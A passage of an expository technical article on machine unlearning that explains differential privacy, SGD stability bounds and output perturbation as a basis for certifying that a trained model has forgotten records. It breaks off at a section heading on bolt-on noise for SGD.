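# Differential privacy and the stability of stochastic gradient descent as a basis for selective forgetting

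## What it means for a trained model to forget a record

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training records from a trained machine-learning model. Cao and Yang coined the term in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). Suppose a hospital has trained a diagnostic model on ten thousand patient files and one patient withdraws consent. The hospital can easily delete the file, but the file has already influenced the model. Article 17 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the British copy of the European Union's law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay".

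Some unlearning methods come with a proof that the model after unlearning is statistically almost the same as a model that never saw the record. These proofs define "almost the same" using differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about people without exposing any one person. They rely mainly on the stability of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the procedure used to train nearly all modern models. Stability means that replacing one record among many changes the trained model only slightly, so a modest amount of random noise can hide the difference. How useful the proofs are depends on how small that change is and what they assume about the model.

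### How records shape the weights

A record z is a single training example, such as an X-ray with its diagnosis or a passage of text. A model is a formula with d adjustable numbers, the weights θ, and in a large language model d runs to many billions. The loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model with weights θ does on record z. Training on a dataset D of n records means looking for weights with a low average loss,

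$$L_D(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

The gradient ∇ℓ(θ; z) lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, so a short move against the gradient lowers the loss. Averaging the gradient over all n records before every move would be slow. SGD instead draws a small random group of b records, a mini-batch B_t, and at step t sets

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_{t-1}; z_i).$$

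The step size η fixes how far each move goes, and training stops after T steps.

The network's starting weights and the choice of mini-batches are random. Both are determined by a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so a new seed gives different weights from the same data. The output of a training algorithm A on D, written A(D), is therefore a probability distribution over weights, and the model that a company deploys is one draw from it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the test of forgetting is whether the distribution of treated models is close to the distribution of retrained models. Comparing one treated model with one retrained model, weight by weight, shows little, because two models retrained with different seeds also differ.

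### Why deleting the file is not enough

Deleting a record from a database keeps it out of future training runs but doesn't remove its influence on models already trained on it. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) points out that this influence may be significant.

A model with a single weight shows why an engineer cannot just subtract the record's contribution. Let the loss be (θ − z)²/2, so that the gradient is θ − z, and take η = 0.1, one record per step and a start at θ = 0. A record z = 10 moves the weight to 1, and a second record z = 0 then moves it to 0.9. Without the first record, the weight would have stayed at 0. An engineer who logged the first move and subtracts it gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 instead of 0, because the first record also changed the size of the second step. In a real network, every later gradient depends in this way on every earlier record.

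Some simpler models do allow subtraction. If the "model" is just the average θ of n numbers, then the average without a forget set F of m numbers is

$$\theta' = \frac{n}{n-m}\Big(\theta - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in F} z\Big),$$

an example that Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, use for perfect forgetting at almost no cost. Cao and Yang's own method works on the same principle, for learning algorithms that touch the data only through a small number of sums. SGD on a neural network does not reduce to a few stored sums.

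An outsider can sometimes detect the trace that a record leaves. A membership inference attack guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data. Strong versions of the attack need many reference models, which the attacker trains with the same design as the target model but on different random subsets of similar data. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss on the record is closer to the losses of reference models trained with the record or those trained without it.

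Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to test a membership inference attack on language models of 10 million to 1 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random outside record, where 0.5 is pure guessing. On models that had passed once over a typical amount of text, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend across model sizes. Repetition made the attack easier, and the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained a 44-million-weight model twice on half the text instead of once on all of it. The average record therefore leaves a faint but real trace in such a model, and some individual records may stand out far more.

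The records a model memorizes tend to be unusual. Triantafillou and colleagues use Vitaly Feldman's memorization score, which is the probability that a model trained with the record predicts its given label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. A picture of a cat labeled "chair" scores high, since no model would predict that label unless it had trained on the picture. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero, because the model can learn to label it from the other cat pictures.

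### The retrained model as the standard

The score also gives a standard for forgetting, which is the retrained model, trained from scratch on the retain set (D without F). A retrained model will usually still recognise the ordinary cat, so a model that has forgotten that record should too. Forgetting should remove only what the model would not have learned without the records in F. Making the model fail on those records would be a mistake, and might give an attacker a clue. Triantafillou and colleagues prefer to call removing the records' influence "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set holds only examples. The literature on guarantees still uses "unlearning" for both.

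Retraining a model without the record forgets it perfectly, but retraining can be slow and expensive. In 2015, Cao and Yang described a malware detector that took over a day to retrain, compared with less than a second to update using their sums. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives a median estimate of $490 million for the cost of training Grok 4, a 2025 language model. It also found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Retraining would skip the experiments that precede a final run, which can cost far more than the run itself. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion of research computing in 2024 went to the final runs of released models. Even so, no company can afford a final run each time somebody asks to be forgotten.

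*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on a public competition in unlearning methods, identifies retraining all or part of the model as the only known exact approach for models like deep networks. Methods that take less computation are approximate, and each needs a statement of how close its result is to that of retraining without the record.

### Closeness as a limit on an attacker

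Let X and Y be two random outputs, for instance the weights of an unlearned model and those of a retrained one. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible outputs,

$$P[X \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[Y \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad P[Y \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[X \in S] + \delta.$$

When ε = δ = 0, the two distributions are identical. A positive ε lets the probability of any event differ by a factor of up to e^ε, and δ allows an additional additive difference that matters mostly for rare events.

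The parameters ε and δ limit how well an attacker can tell X from Y. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) builds its theory on this interpretation, and *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) presents it as equivalent to the definition by inequalities. An attacker receives a set of weights and has to decide whether it came from unlearning (X) or from retraining (Y). Let S be the set of outputs for which the attacker answers "unlearned". The false-positive rate is then α = P[Y ∈ S], and the left-hand inequality caps the share of unlearned models that the attacker catches at e^ε α + δ. For ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the cap is 2.718 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 2.7%, compared with 1% for an attacker who guesses "unlearned" at random 1% of the time.

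The cap rises quickly with ε, from about 20% at ε = 3 to 55% at ε = 4. At ε = 8 the formula gives a number far above 1, so only the right-hand inequality still limits the attacker. Applied to the outputs outside S, that inequality implies that the attacker misses at least a fraction e^(−ε)(1 − α − δ) of the unlearned models. For ε = 8 this fraction is 0.03%, so a test could detect 99.97% of the unlearned models without violating the guarantee.

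These caps hold for every possible test, even one by an attacker who knows the algorithm and all the data except whether the record was ever used in training. Real attacks usually do worse than the caps allow, and a model certified at ε = 8 may well resist all of them. The evidence for its safety would then be the failed attacks, since the certificate allows nearly complete exposure.

### Privacy and unlearning side by side

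Differential privacy and certified unlearning both apply this measure of closeness, to different pairs of outputs. Writing ≈ for (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, and U for an unlearning algorithm that receives the trained model, the forget set and possibly the data, the definitions are

$$\text{differential privacy:}\quad A(D) \approx A(D') \ \text{ for all } D, D' \text{ that differ in one record};$$

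$$\text{certified unlearning:}\quad U(A(D), F, D) \approx A(D \setminus F) \ \text{ for all } D \text{ and every permitted } F.$$

Both guarantees treat the data as fixed and take probabilities only over the algorithm's randomness, so they apply to every record, however unusual.

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of training. It protects all n records, and a deletion request requires no further work because the model never depended much on any single record. DP requires adding noise during training or to its result; DP-SGD, the usual private form of SGD, adds some at every step. Certified unlearning protects only the m records in the forget set, and only after U has run. Before then, there is no limit on how much the model may depend on them.

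The average of n numbers shows that perfect unlearning does not require differential privacy. Publishing the exact average is not differentially private for any finite ε and any δ below 1, because changing one number always changes the result. Yet subtracting any m of the numbers from the total and dividing by n − m unlearns them perfectly, with ε = δ = 0. Differential privacy does, however, imply unlearning for a single record. If A is differentially private, and its guarantee covers removing a record as well as replacing one, an algorithm U that returns the model unchanged already meets the unlearning definition. For larger forget sets, the guarantee weakens by an amount given by the rules of group privacy.

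The definition of differential privacy gives weak protection if δ is too large. A procedure that publishes each person's record with probability δ, and otherwise reveals nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With a million records and δ = 0.00001, it publishes about ten of them. Researchers therefore try to keep δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of records.

### What the unlearned model is compared with

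The definition above, which compares the unlearned model with the retrained model itself, goes back to *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019). *Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) still uses it. A drawback is that if U adds noise to hide what it could not remove, ordinary training has to add noise too. Otherwise, an attacker could easily tell the noisy unlearned model from the noiseless retrained one. The noise added in training would make the model less accurate for every user, even if nobody ever requests a deletion.

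Sekhari and colleagues avoid this by passing the retrained model through the unlearning algorithm as well, with an empty request:

$$U(A(D), F) \approx U(A(D \setminus F), \varnothing).$$

Here U can add noise on both sides of the comparison, so A need not add any. In their version, U also receives a few stored statistics about the data, but not the data itself. Their definition includes the older comparison as a special case.

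However, a useless U can satisfy the empty-request comparison. If U ignores its input and always returns all-zero weights, both sides of the formula are the same model, and the definition holds with ε = δ = 0. This U fails the comparison with the plain retrained model, because A(D∖F) is a working model that all-zero weights do not resemble.

So the empty-request version needs a separate condition on usefulness. Sekhari and colleagues count a deletion only if the expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best achievable. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, instead require that U, given an empty request, return weights close to the ones it received, with the probability of a move longer than r staying below a stated function of r. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) uses an even looser comparison, requiring only that the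 output of U be close to that of some "certifying algorithm" without access to the forget set. The all-zero U passes that too, so an ε under either this comparison or the empty-request one means little without the corresponding accuracy.

### Noise in proportion to distance

The usual way to make two outputs indistinguishable is to show that they lie close together and then to blur both. The sensitivity Δ of a procedure is the largest distance between the weights it produces from two datasets that differ in the records in question. The Gaussian mechanism adds to every weight an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation

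$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

This much noise is enough for (ε, δ)-indistinguishability when 0 < ε ≤ 1. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, its standard deviation is about 4.8Δ. If a thousand people each contribute a number between 0 and 1, replacing one person changes the average by at most 0.001, so Δ = 0.001. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0048 hides that change while leaving the average usable.

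The formula is somewhat wasteful. Dong and colleagues give the exact relation: with r = Δ/σ and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal,

$$\delta = \Phi\Big(\frac{r}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{r}\Big) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\Big(-\frac{r}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{r}\Big).$$

For the same ε and δ, this relation requires only σ ≈ 3.7Δ.

For unlearning, the two vectors are the weights that retraining would have given and the weights that an unlearning procedure using less computation produces before noise is added. The proof has to bound the distance between them without computing the retrained model. Given such a bound, adding enough noise once to the finished weights makes the result statistically hard to distinguish from a retrained model with the same noise added. This scheme is known as output perturbation.

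This is difficult for two reasons. First, the noise is added to all d weights, so the total displacement is about σ√d. With a million weights, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 4,800 times Δ, so the model remains useful only if Δ is very small. Second, SGD is random, so the distance between two runs varies from draw to draw, but the formula requires a bound that always holds. Mu and Klabjan instead use a bound on the mean squared distance over suitably paired runs. This requires a σ larger by a factor of 1/√δ, which is 316 at δ = 0.00001, and weakens the guarantee by replacing δ with 2δ.

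### The shape of the loss

The size of Δ depends on the loss, and nearly every theorem on the subject assumes that the loss has one or more of four properties. Each property must hold for every record z and every pair of weight vectors θ and θ′.

A loss is *Lipschitz* with constant G if it never changes faster than G per unit of distance, which for a differentiable loss means that no gradient is longer than G. One record can then push the weights by at most ηG when a step uses it alone:

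$$|\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta'; z)| \le G\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

It is *smooth* with constant β if the gradient itself changes gradually, so that two runs at nearby weights receive nearly the same push from the same record:

$$\|\nabla\ell(\theta; z) - \nabla\ell(\theta'; z)\| \le \beta\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

It is *convex* if its graph never dips below any of its tangents, as with a bowl or a flat-bottomed valley. Such a loss has no separate low points for two runs to get trapped in:

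$$\ell(\theta; z) \ge \ell(\theta'; z) + \langle \nabla\ell(\theta'; z),\, \theta - \theta' \rangle.$$

And it is *strongly convex* with constant μ > 0 if it curves upward everywhere at least as much as a certain parabola, which gives it a single lowest point:

$$\ell(\theta; z) \ge \ell(\theta'; z) + \langle \nabla\ell(\theta'; z),\, \theta - \theta' \rangle + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \theta'\|^2.$$

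The one-weight loss (θ − z)²/2 is smooth and strongly convex with β = μ = 1, so the shift in the two-record example shrinks. The first record shifted the weight by 1, the next step reduced the shift to 0.9, and each further step on a shared record would remove a tenth of the remaining shift. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no prediction, has a convex loss, and a small penalty on large weights makes it strongly convex. The loss of a deep network is not convex, and two training runs that start with nearly the same weights can end with very different ones.

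The assumptions can also conflict. The gradient of a strongly convex loss grows without limit as the weights move away from the minimum, so no such loss is Lipschitz over the whole space. Proofs that need both properties have to assume that the weights stay in a bounded region, which the training algorithm typically ensures by projecting them back into it after every step.

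## 2002 to 2016: how much the result of SGD depends on one record

A proof of forgetting requires a bound on how far one record can move the trained weights. Researchers first derived such bounds to explain generalization, which is when a model that does well on its training records also does well on new ones, as usually happens. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) traced this property to stability, meaning that removing any one record hardly changes the model's predictions. A stable model's low training loss cannot come from memorizing records one by one.

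They call an algorithm A *uniformly stable* with constant s if, for every dataset D, every record z_i in it and every test example z,

$$|\ell(A(D); z) - \ell(A(D \setminus \{z_i\}); z)| \le s.$$

The comparison is with a model retrained without the record, although deletion requests were not the motivation in 2002. If removing a record changes the loss by at most s, replacing it changes the loss by at most 2s, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition.

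Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that, with probability at least 1 − p over the draw of the training data, the expected loss L on new data satisfies

$$L \le L_D + 2s + (4ns + 1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{2n}}.$$

For n = 50,000 and p = 0.01, a stability of s = 1/n keeps the gap between training loss and loss on new data below about 0.034. With s = 1/√n, the formula only limits the gap to about 6, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. "Stability and Generalization" therefore calls an algorithm "stable" only if its s falls as 1/n.

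They proved this rate for models that exactly minimize the average loss plus a penalty on large weights, such as support vector machine classifiers. At the minimum, the gradients from all the records and the penalty sum to zero. Removing one record leaves a gradient of length at most G/n at that point. The penalized loss is strongly convex, so its gradient grows by at least μ per unit of distance from the minimum, and the new minimum lies within G/(μn) of the old one.

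This theorem does not cover SGD. The proof starts from a point where the gradients cancel, and SGD usually stops before reaching one. The theory also assumes that the algorithm uses no randomness and that its result doesn't depend on the order of the records, but SGD's weights depend on both the random seed and the order.

### Two runs with one seed

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, extended the idea to SGD by following the training procedure itself, step by step, instead of its end point. Their version of uniform stability averages over the seed. For all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every z, it requires

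$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(A(D); z) - \ell(A(D'); z)] \le s.$$

The average gap between the loss on training records and the loss on new records is then at most s. Before training, a record in D and a fresh record from the same source are interchangeable, so the model can do better on the training record only to the extent that swapping the two changes the loss.

The bound on s comes from running SGD on D and on D′ with the same starting weights and seed, so that both runs draw the record in the same position at every step. This is a coupling, meaning that two random processes share their random choices. The coupling does not change s, because each run on its own is still ordinary SGD and the difference between two averages does not depend on how the runs are paired. Let Δ_t be the distance ‖θ_t − θ′_t‖ between the two sets of weights after t steps. Since the loss changes by at most G per unit of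 distance, s is at most G times the expected value of Δ_T.

With mini-batches of one record, there is a probability of 1 − 1/n that both runs draw a record that the two datasets share. The gradients may still differ, because each run evaluates its gradient at its own weights. In a model with a single weight, if the runs' weights differ by Δ, their gradients differ by hΔ, where h is the average curvature of the loss between the two weights. The step then multiplies the distance between the weights by |1 − ηh|. For a smooth loss, h lies between −β and β, so the distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + ηβ. If the loss is also convex, h cannot be negative, and the factor is at most 1 if η ≤ 2/β. If it is strongly convex, h is at least μ, and for η ≤ 1/β the factor is at most 1 − ημ, so the step is a contraction, which brings the runs closer together. The same bounds hold for any number of weights.

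With probability 1/n, the runs draw the one record that differs. Nothing relates the two gradients in that case, but neither is longer than G, so the step adds at most 2ηG to the distance. Writing a for the expansion factor, the growth recursion is

$$\Delta_t \le \begin{cases} a\,\Delta_{t-1} & \text{same record drawn,} \\ \min(a, 1)\,\Delta_{t-1} + 2\eta G & \text{differing record drawn.} \end{cases}$$

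Averaging over the two cases gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \le a\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{t-1}] + \frac{2\eta G}{n}.$$

### Convex and strongly convex losses

For a convex loss a = 1, so each step adds at most 2ηG/n to the expected distance. The runs start together, and after T steps

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_T] \le \frac{2G\eta T}{n}.$$

For a strongly convex loss, later steps shrink whatever difference earlier steps created. The contributions form a geometric series:

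$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_T] \le \frac{2\eta G}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1 - \eta\mu)^k = \frac{2G}{\mu n}.$$

The step size cancels, and the bound no longer depends on T. The result is twice the distance G/(μn) for removing a record from an exact minimizer, as expected, since a replacement removes one record and adds another. The same bound therefore holds for SGD on such a loss as for the exact minimizer, however many steps SGD runs.

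With n = 50,000 records, G = 1, η = 0.01 and ten passes over the data (T = 500,000), the expected distance for a convex loss is at most 2 × 0.01 × 500,000 / 50,000 = 0.2. SGD draws the differing record ten times on average, and each draw adds at most 0.02. If the loss is also strongly convex with μ = 0.01, the bound falls to 2/(0.01 × 50,000) = 0.004. The geometric series gets within 1% of this limit after about 46,000 steps, which is less than one pass, so further passes barely increase the bound.

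Larger mini-batches don't change how much each step adds to the bound. A batch of b records contains the differing one with probability b/n, but that record then has a weight of only 1/b in the gradient. Ten passes in batches of 100 take 5,000 steps, so the convex bound drops from 0.2 to 0.002 if the step size stays at 0.01. In practice, engineers often raise the step size along with the batch size, which reverses part of this reduction.

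Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, showed that no proof could improve these bounds by more than a constant factor. They constructed smooth convex losses for which the stability constant grows in proportion to ηT/n, and strongly convex losses for which it is of order 1/(μn).

These theorems compare two datasets of the same size, while a retrained model is trained on one record fewer. The bounds still hold if the coupling is changed so that whenever the original run draws the record to be forgotten, the retrained run draws one of its n − 1 records at random. The retrained run still draws every record with equal probability, and the two runs still use different records with probability 1/n. Forgetting m records raises this probability to m/n and multiplies both bounds by m.

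### Losses that are not convex

Without convexity, a = 1 + ηβ, and the recursion with constant steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_T] \le \frac{2G}{\beta n}\big((1 + \eta\beta)^T - 1\big).$$

Each step can enlarge the difference accumulated over earlier steps, so the factors multiply. With β = 1 in the running example, the bound is already 0.84 after 1,000 steps and has more than 2,000 digits after all 500,000.

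Such growth can happen when the loss near some point looks like a ridge, −βθ²/2. Two weights on opposite sides of the top then move apart, and each step multiplies their distance by exactly 1 + ηβ. Zhang and colleagues used such downward curvature to build a smooth loss on which the stability constant of SGD with a fixed step size grows exponentially in T. Any useful bound for deep networks therefore has to assume something more about the loss or change the training.

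Hardt and colleagues changed the training, by requiring step sizes η_t that never increase and stay below c/t for some constant c. The expansion factors from step t to step T then multiply to about (T/t)^{βc}, a power of T instead of an exponential. They also used the fact that the two runs are identical until SGD first encounters the differing record, which usually takes a while. Pick a cutoff t₀. The chance that SGD has drawn the record by then is at most t₀/n, and the proof gives up on those runs and charges them the largest possible loss difference, which is 1 if the loss lies between 0 and 1. In the remaining runs, the distance is still zero at step t₀, when the steps have already become small. Adding the two parts gives

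$$s \le \frac{t_0}{n} + \frac{2G^2}{\beta(n-1)}\Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c}.$$

A late cutoff raises the first term and lowers the second. Choosing t₀ to balance them yields the theorem:

$$s \le \frac{1 + 1/(\beta c)}{n - 1}\,(2cG^2)^{\frac{1}{\beta c + 1}}\,T^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c + 1}}.$$

With G = β = c = 1 and the n and T of the running example, the best cutoff is t₀ = 1,000. Each term is then about 0.02, and s is at most 0.04. The argument depends on SGD drawing only a few records at a time. Gradient descent on the full dataset uses every record in its first step, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it on nonconvex losses.

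A bound of 0.04 is respectable for generalization but helps little with forgetting. The proof gives no bound on the weights in the runs that draw the record early, which can be up to 2% of all runs, whereas a certificate with δ = 0.00001 can ignore only one run in 100,000. At n = 50,000, even one step before the cutoff would exceed that allowance, because each step has a 1 in 50,000 chance of drawing the record.

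The shrinking steps are also a poor match for practice. With c = 1, the 500,000 step sizes add up to less than 14, compared with 5,000 for constant steps of 0.01. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, found that an image classifier learned faster and ended more accurate with steps proportional to 1/√t than with steps proportional to 1/t. They also proved a generalization bound for the larger steps. It covers certain networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a power of that number, so a classification depends only on the direction of the weight vector. In their setting the vector shrinks during training, and a step of order 1/√t turns its direction by only about 1/t. The bound concerns the loss for that direction, so it does not limit the distance between the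 full weight vectors.

Real networks are less sensitive to a single record than the exponential bound suggests. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same seed on datasets that differed in one random record, using three image collections and a small body of text. The distance between the weights grew more slowly than in proportion to the number of training steps, even when the step size was constant. The distance also depended on when the differing record was used, most visibly on ImageNet, the largest image collection, where a record at the start of each pass drove the weights much further apart than one at the end.

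In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found a stronger form of this sensitivity. During an initial "chaotic" phase, even tiny perturbations reliably sent otherwise identical training runs towards different minima of the loss, and the effect faded rapidly as training went on. The two sets of experiments are compatible, since the distance between two runs can jump early and then grow slowly. Neither provides a number that a proof could use, because both measure typical behaviour rather than the worst case.

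### Kinks and momentum

The theorems for convex losses also assume smoothness, but some common losses have kinks. For example, the slope of the loss |θ| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If two runs are at θ = 0.001 and θ′ = −0.001, a step of size 0.01 on the same record moves them to −0.009 and 0.009. The distance between them grows ninefold even though the loss is convex.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how much damage this can do. On a shared record, convexity still prevents the gradients from pulling the runs apart to first order, and what remains is overshoot, which adds at most 4G²η² to the squared distance. Over T steps the overshoot can therefore contribute at most 2Gη√T to the distance itself. Their full bound is

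$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_T] \le 4G\Big(\eta\sqrt{T} + \frac{\eta T}{n}\Big).$$

In the running example, this bound is about 28.7, compared with 0.2 for the smooth bound. If training keeps the weights within a ball of radius 1, no two points are more than 2 apart, so the bound adds no information. They proved that the extra term is unavoidable in models with many weights. Much smaller steps restore stability, but reaching the best possible error on new data then takes about n² steps, or 50,000 passes in the example.

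Bassily and colleagues also proved versions that hold with high probability over the seed, or for every order of the records if each pass uses each record once. These versions bound the distance between the weights directly, which made them useful for private training.

Hardt and colleagues had left open the question of momentum. With momentum, SGD moves along a running sum of past gradients, in which each gradient is multiplied by a factor ρ, often 0.9, at every step. They suspected that this speeds up training but worsens generalization. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) showed that for smooth convex losses and small enough steps, momentum worsens the stability bound by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − ρ)^{3/2}, or 32 for ρ = 0.9. Part of this factor comes from longer steps, because at ρ = 0.9 each gradient eventually moves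 the weights about ten times as far as it would without momentum.

The result uses a weaker kind of stability, which averages over randomly drawn datasets and replacement records. In the worst case, one record can affect the trained model far more. Lei and colleagues point to a smooth convex problem, constructed by Attia and Koren, on which a full-dataset method with Nesterov momentum has a uniform stability constant that grows exponentially with the number of steps. An average over records is enough for generalization, but a person who asks to be forgotten may be an outlier whose record has much more influence than the average.

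### Why close weights can still reveal a record

The distances 0.2 and 0.004 are averages over the seed. If SGD draws the differing record in its last step, that step alone can separate the runs by 0.02, five times the average bound in the strongly convex case, because no later step shrinks the difference. Shuffling the records and using each one once per pass makes the distance depend less on the seed. SGD then uses the differing record exactly ten times, and 0.2 becomes a limit for every run on a smooth convex loss. In the strongly convex case, the limit for every run is still about 0.02.

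Uniform stability concerns only the loss. An algorithm could write a training record into the last few digits of the weights, where it would barely affect any prediction. The algorithm's stability constant would stay tiny, but anyone who knew where to look could read the record back.

Without added noise, the published weights can reveal whether a record was used, even if removing it changes them only slightly for every seed. An attacker who knows the seed and the other 49,999 records can train the model with and without the last record and check which result matches the published weights. If the seed is secret, the randomness of SGD may blur the difference, but the stability theorems don't quantify how much. They do bound the distance between the two results, which later methods could use to set the amount of noise.

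## 2015 to 2017: from stable training to differentially private training

Uniform stability and differential privacy both limit how much one record can change the result of training. Uniform stability limits the change in the expected loss, while differential privacy limits the change in the probability of every possible set of weights. Differential privacy therefore implies uniform stability, but a stable algorithm can still expose all of its training data. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers worked out what else a stable algorithm needs to be private, and how to train privately with SGD.

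### Privacy implies stability

Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *Learning with Differential Privacy*, wrote out a proof of what they called a folklore observation. Suppose that A is (ε, δ)-differentially private and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Let p and p′ be the probability densities of the weights A(D) and A(D′), where D and D′ differ in one record, and let E be the set of weights at which p ≥ p′. For any test example z,

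$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(D); z)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(A(D'); z)] = \int \ell(\theta; z)\,(p - p')\,d\theta \le \int_E (p - p')\,d\theta.$$

The inequality holds because p − p′ is negative outside E and the loss is at most 1 inside it. The last integral equals P[A(D) ∈ E] − P[A(D′) ∈ E], and by the definition of differential privacy

$$P[A(D) \in E] - P[A(D') \in E] \le (e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\,P[A(D') \in E] + \delta \le e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta.$$

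So A is uniformly stable with s = e^ε − 1 + δ. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the loss or the training method.

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 the bound is 0.105, but above ε = 0.69 it exceeds 1 and adds no information. The proof uses the privacy inequality in only one direction. Applying it to the outputs outside E as well, and adding the two results, gives

$$s \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1},$$

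a bound found in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013). At ε = 1 it is 0.46. An algorithm that reports one person's yes-or-no answer truthfully 73% of the time and falsely otherwise has exactly ε = 1, and changing the answer shifts the probability of "yes" by 0.46, so no smaller bound can hold for every private algorithm.

A particular algorithm's stability constant may be far lower than the general bound, and Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, expect the bound to be loose for this reason. In the previous section's running example, with n = 50,000 records, G = 1 and a strongly convex loss with μ = 0.01, SGD has s ≤ 0.004 without any noise. Adding the same noise to the weights of both runs leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the noisy version also satisfies s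 ≤ 0.004.

### Stability does not imply privacy

The exact average of a set of numbers is very stable, but publishing it is not differentially private. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is (θ − z)²/2, replacing one of 50,000 records changes both the average and the loss by at most 0.00002. But anyone who knows the other 49,999 numbers can work out the last one exactly by subtraction. Wang and colleagues point out that the same problem affects any deterministic algorithm whose output depends on the data. For some dataset, changing one record changes the output, so the probability of the old output drops from 1 to 0.

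A little noise would make the average differentially private, because its sensitivity is only 0.00002. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where a little noise is not enough. Suppose the loss is the same for all weights, and the algorithm returns the weights h₁ on D and h₂ on D′. Its stability constant is 0, but h₁ and h₂ can be arbitrarily far apart. If the noise is small compared with that distance, the two outputs are still easy to tell apart.

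A constant loss is artificial, but different weights can also give the same loss in neural networks. Many networks use units that output the larger of zero and a weighted sum. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by 1,000 and dividing the weights out of it by 1,000 leaves the network's predictions unchanged. An algorithm could use this scaling to mark whether a certain record was in the training data, and no test of the loss would reveal the mark.

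Strong convexity rules this out, because distant weights cannot all have nearly the lowest loss. Watson, Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2020), in *Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used this to prove a partial converse for exact minimizers. Let θ minimize the average loss on D, and θ′ the average loss on D′. If the algorithm has stability constant s, the average loss on D at θ′ is at most s above its minimum. Strong convexity makes it at least (μ/2)‖θ − θ′‖² above the minimum, so

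$$\|\theta - \theta'\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2s}{\mu}}.$$

With s = 0.004 and μ = 0.01, the conversion gives a distance bound of 0.89, more than 200 times the bound of 0.004 that comes from tracking the weights directly.

A private version of a stable algorithm therefore needs a bound on the distance between the weights themselves when trained on any two datasets that differ in one record, and random noise scaled to that bound.

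### Noise added to an exact minimizer

Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues applied this recipe to exact minimizers of strongly convex losses, whose sensitivity they bounded by 4G/(μn). They tested it on linear regression that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from genetic and other data. An earlier private method was unacceptably inaccurate even at ε = 5, while output perturbation gave accurate models at ε = 0.1. The more accurate models also made it easier to infer a patient's genetic markers from the dose. Differential privacy limits how much including one patient's data can change what a model reveals, but it doesn't hide the link between genes and dose, which holds for patients in general.

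SGD rarely reaches the exact minimizer, so the bound does not apply to the weights it returns. *Efficient Private ERM for Smooth Objectives* (2017) adapted the stability argument of Hardt and colleagues to remove the need for an exact minimizer when gradient descent runs on the full dataset. The corresponding result for SGD has to account for the random order of the records.

### Bolt-on noise for SGD

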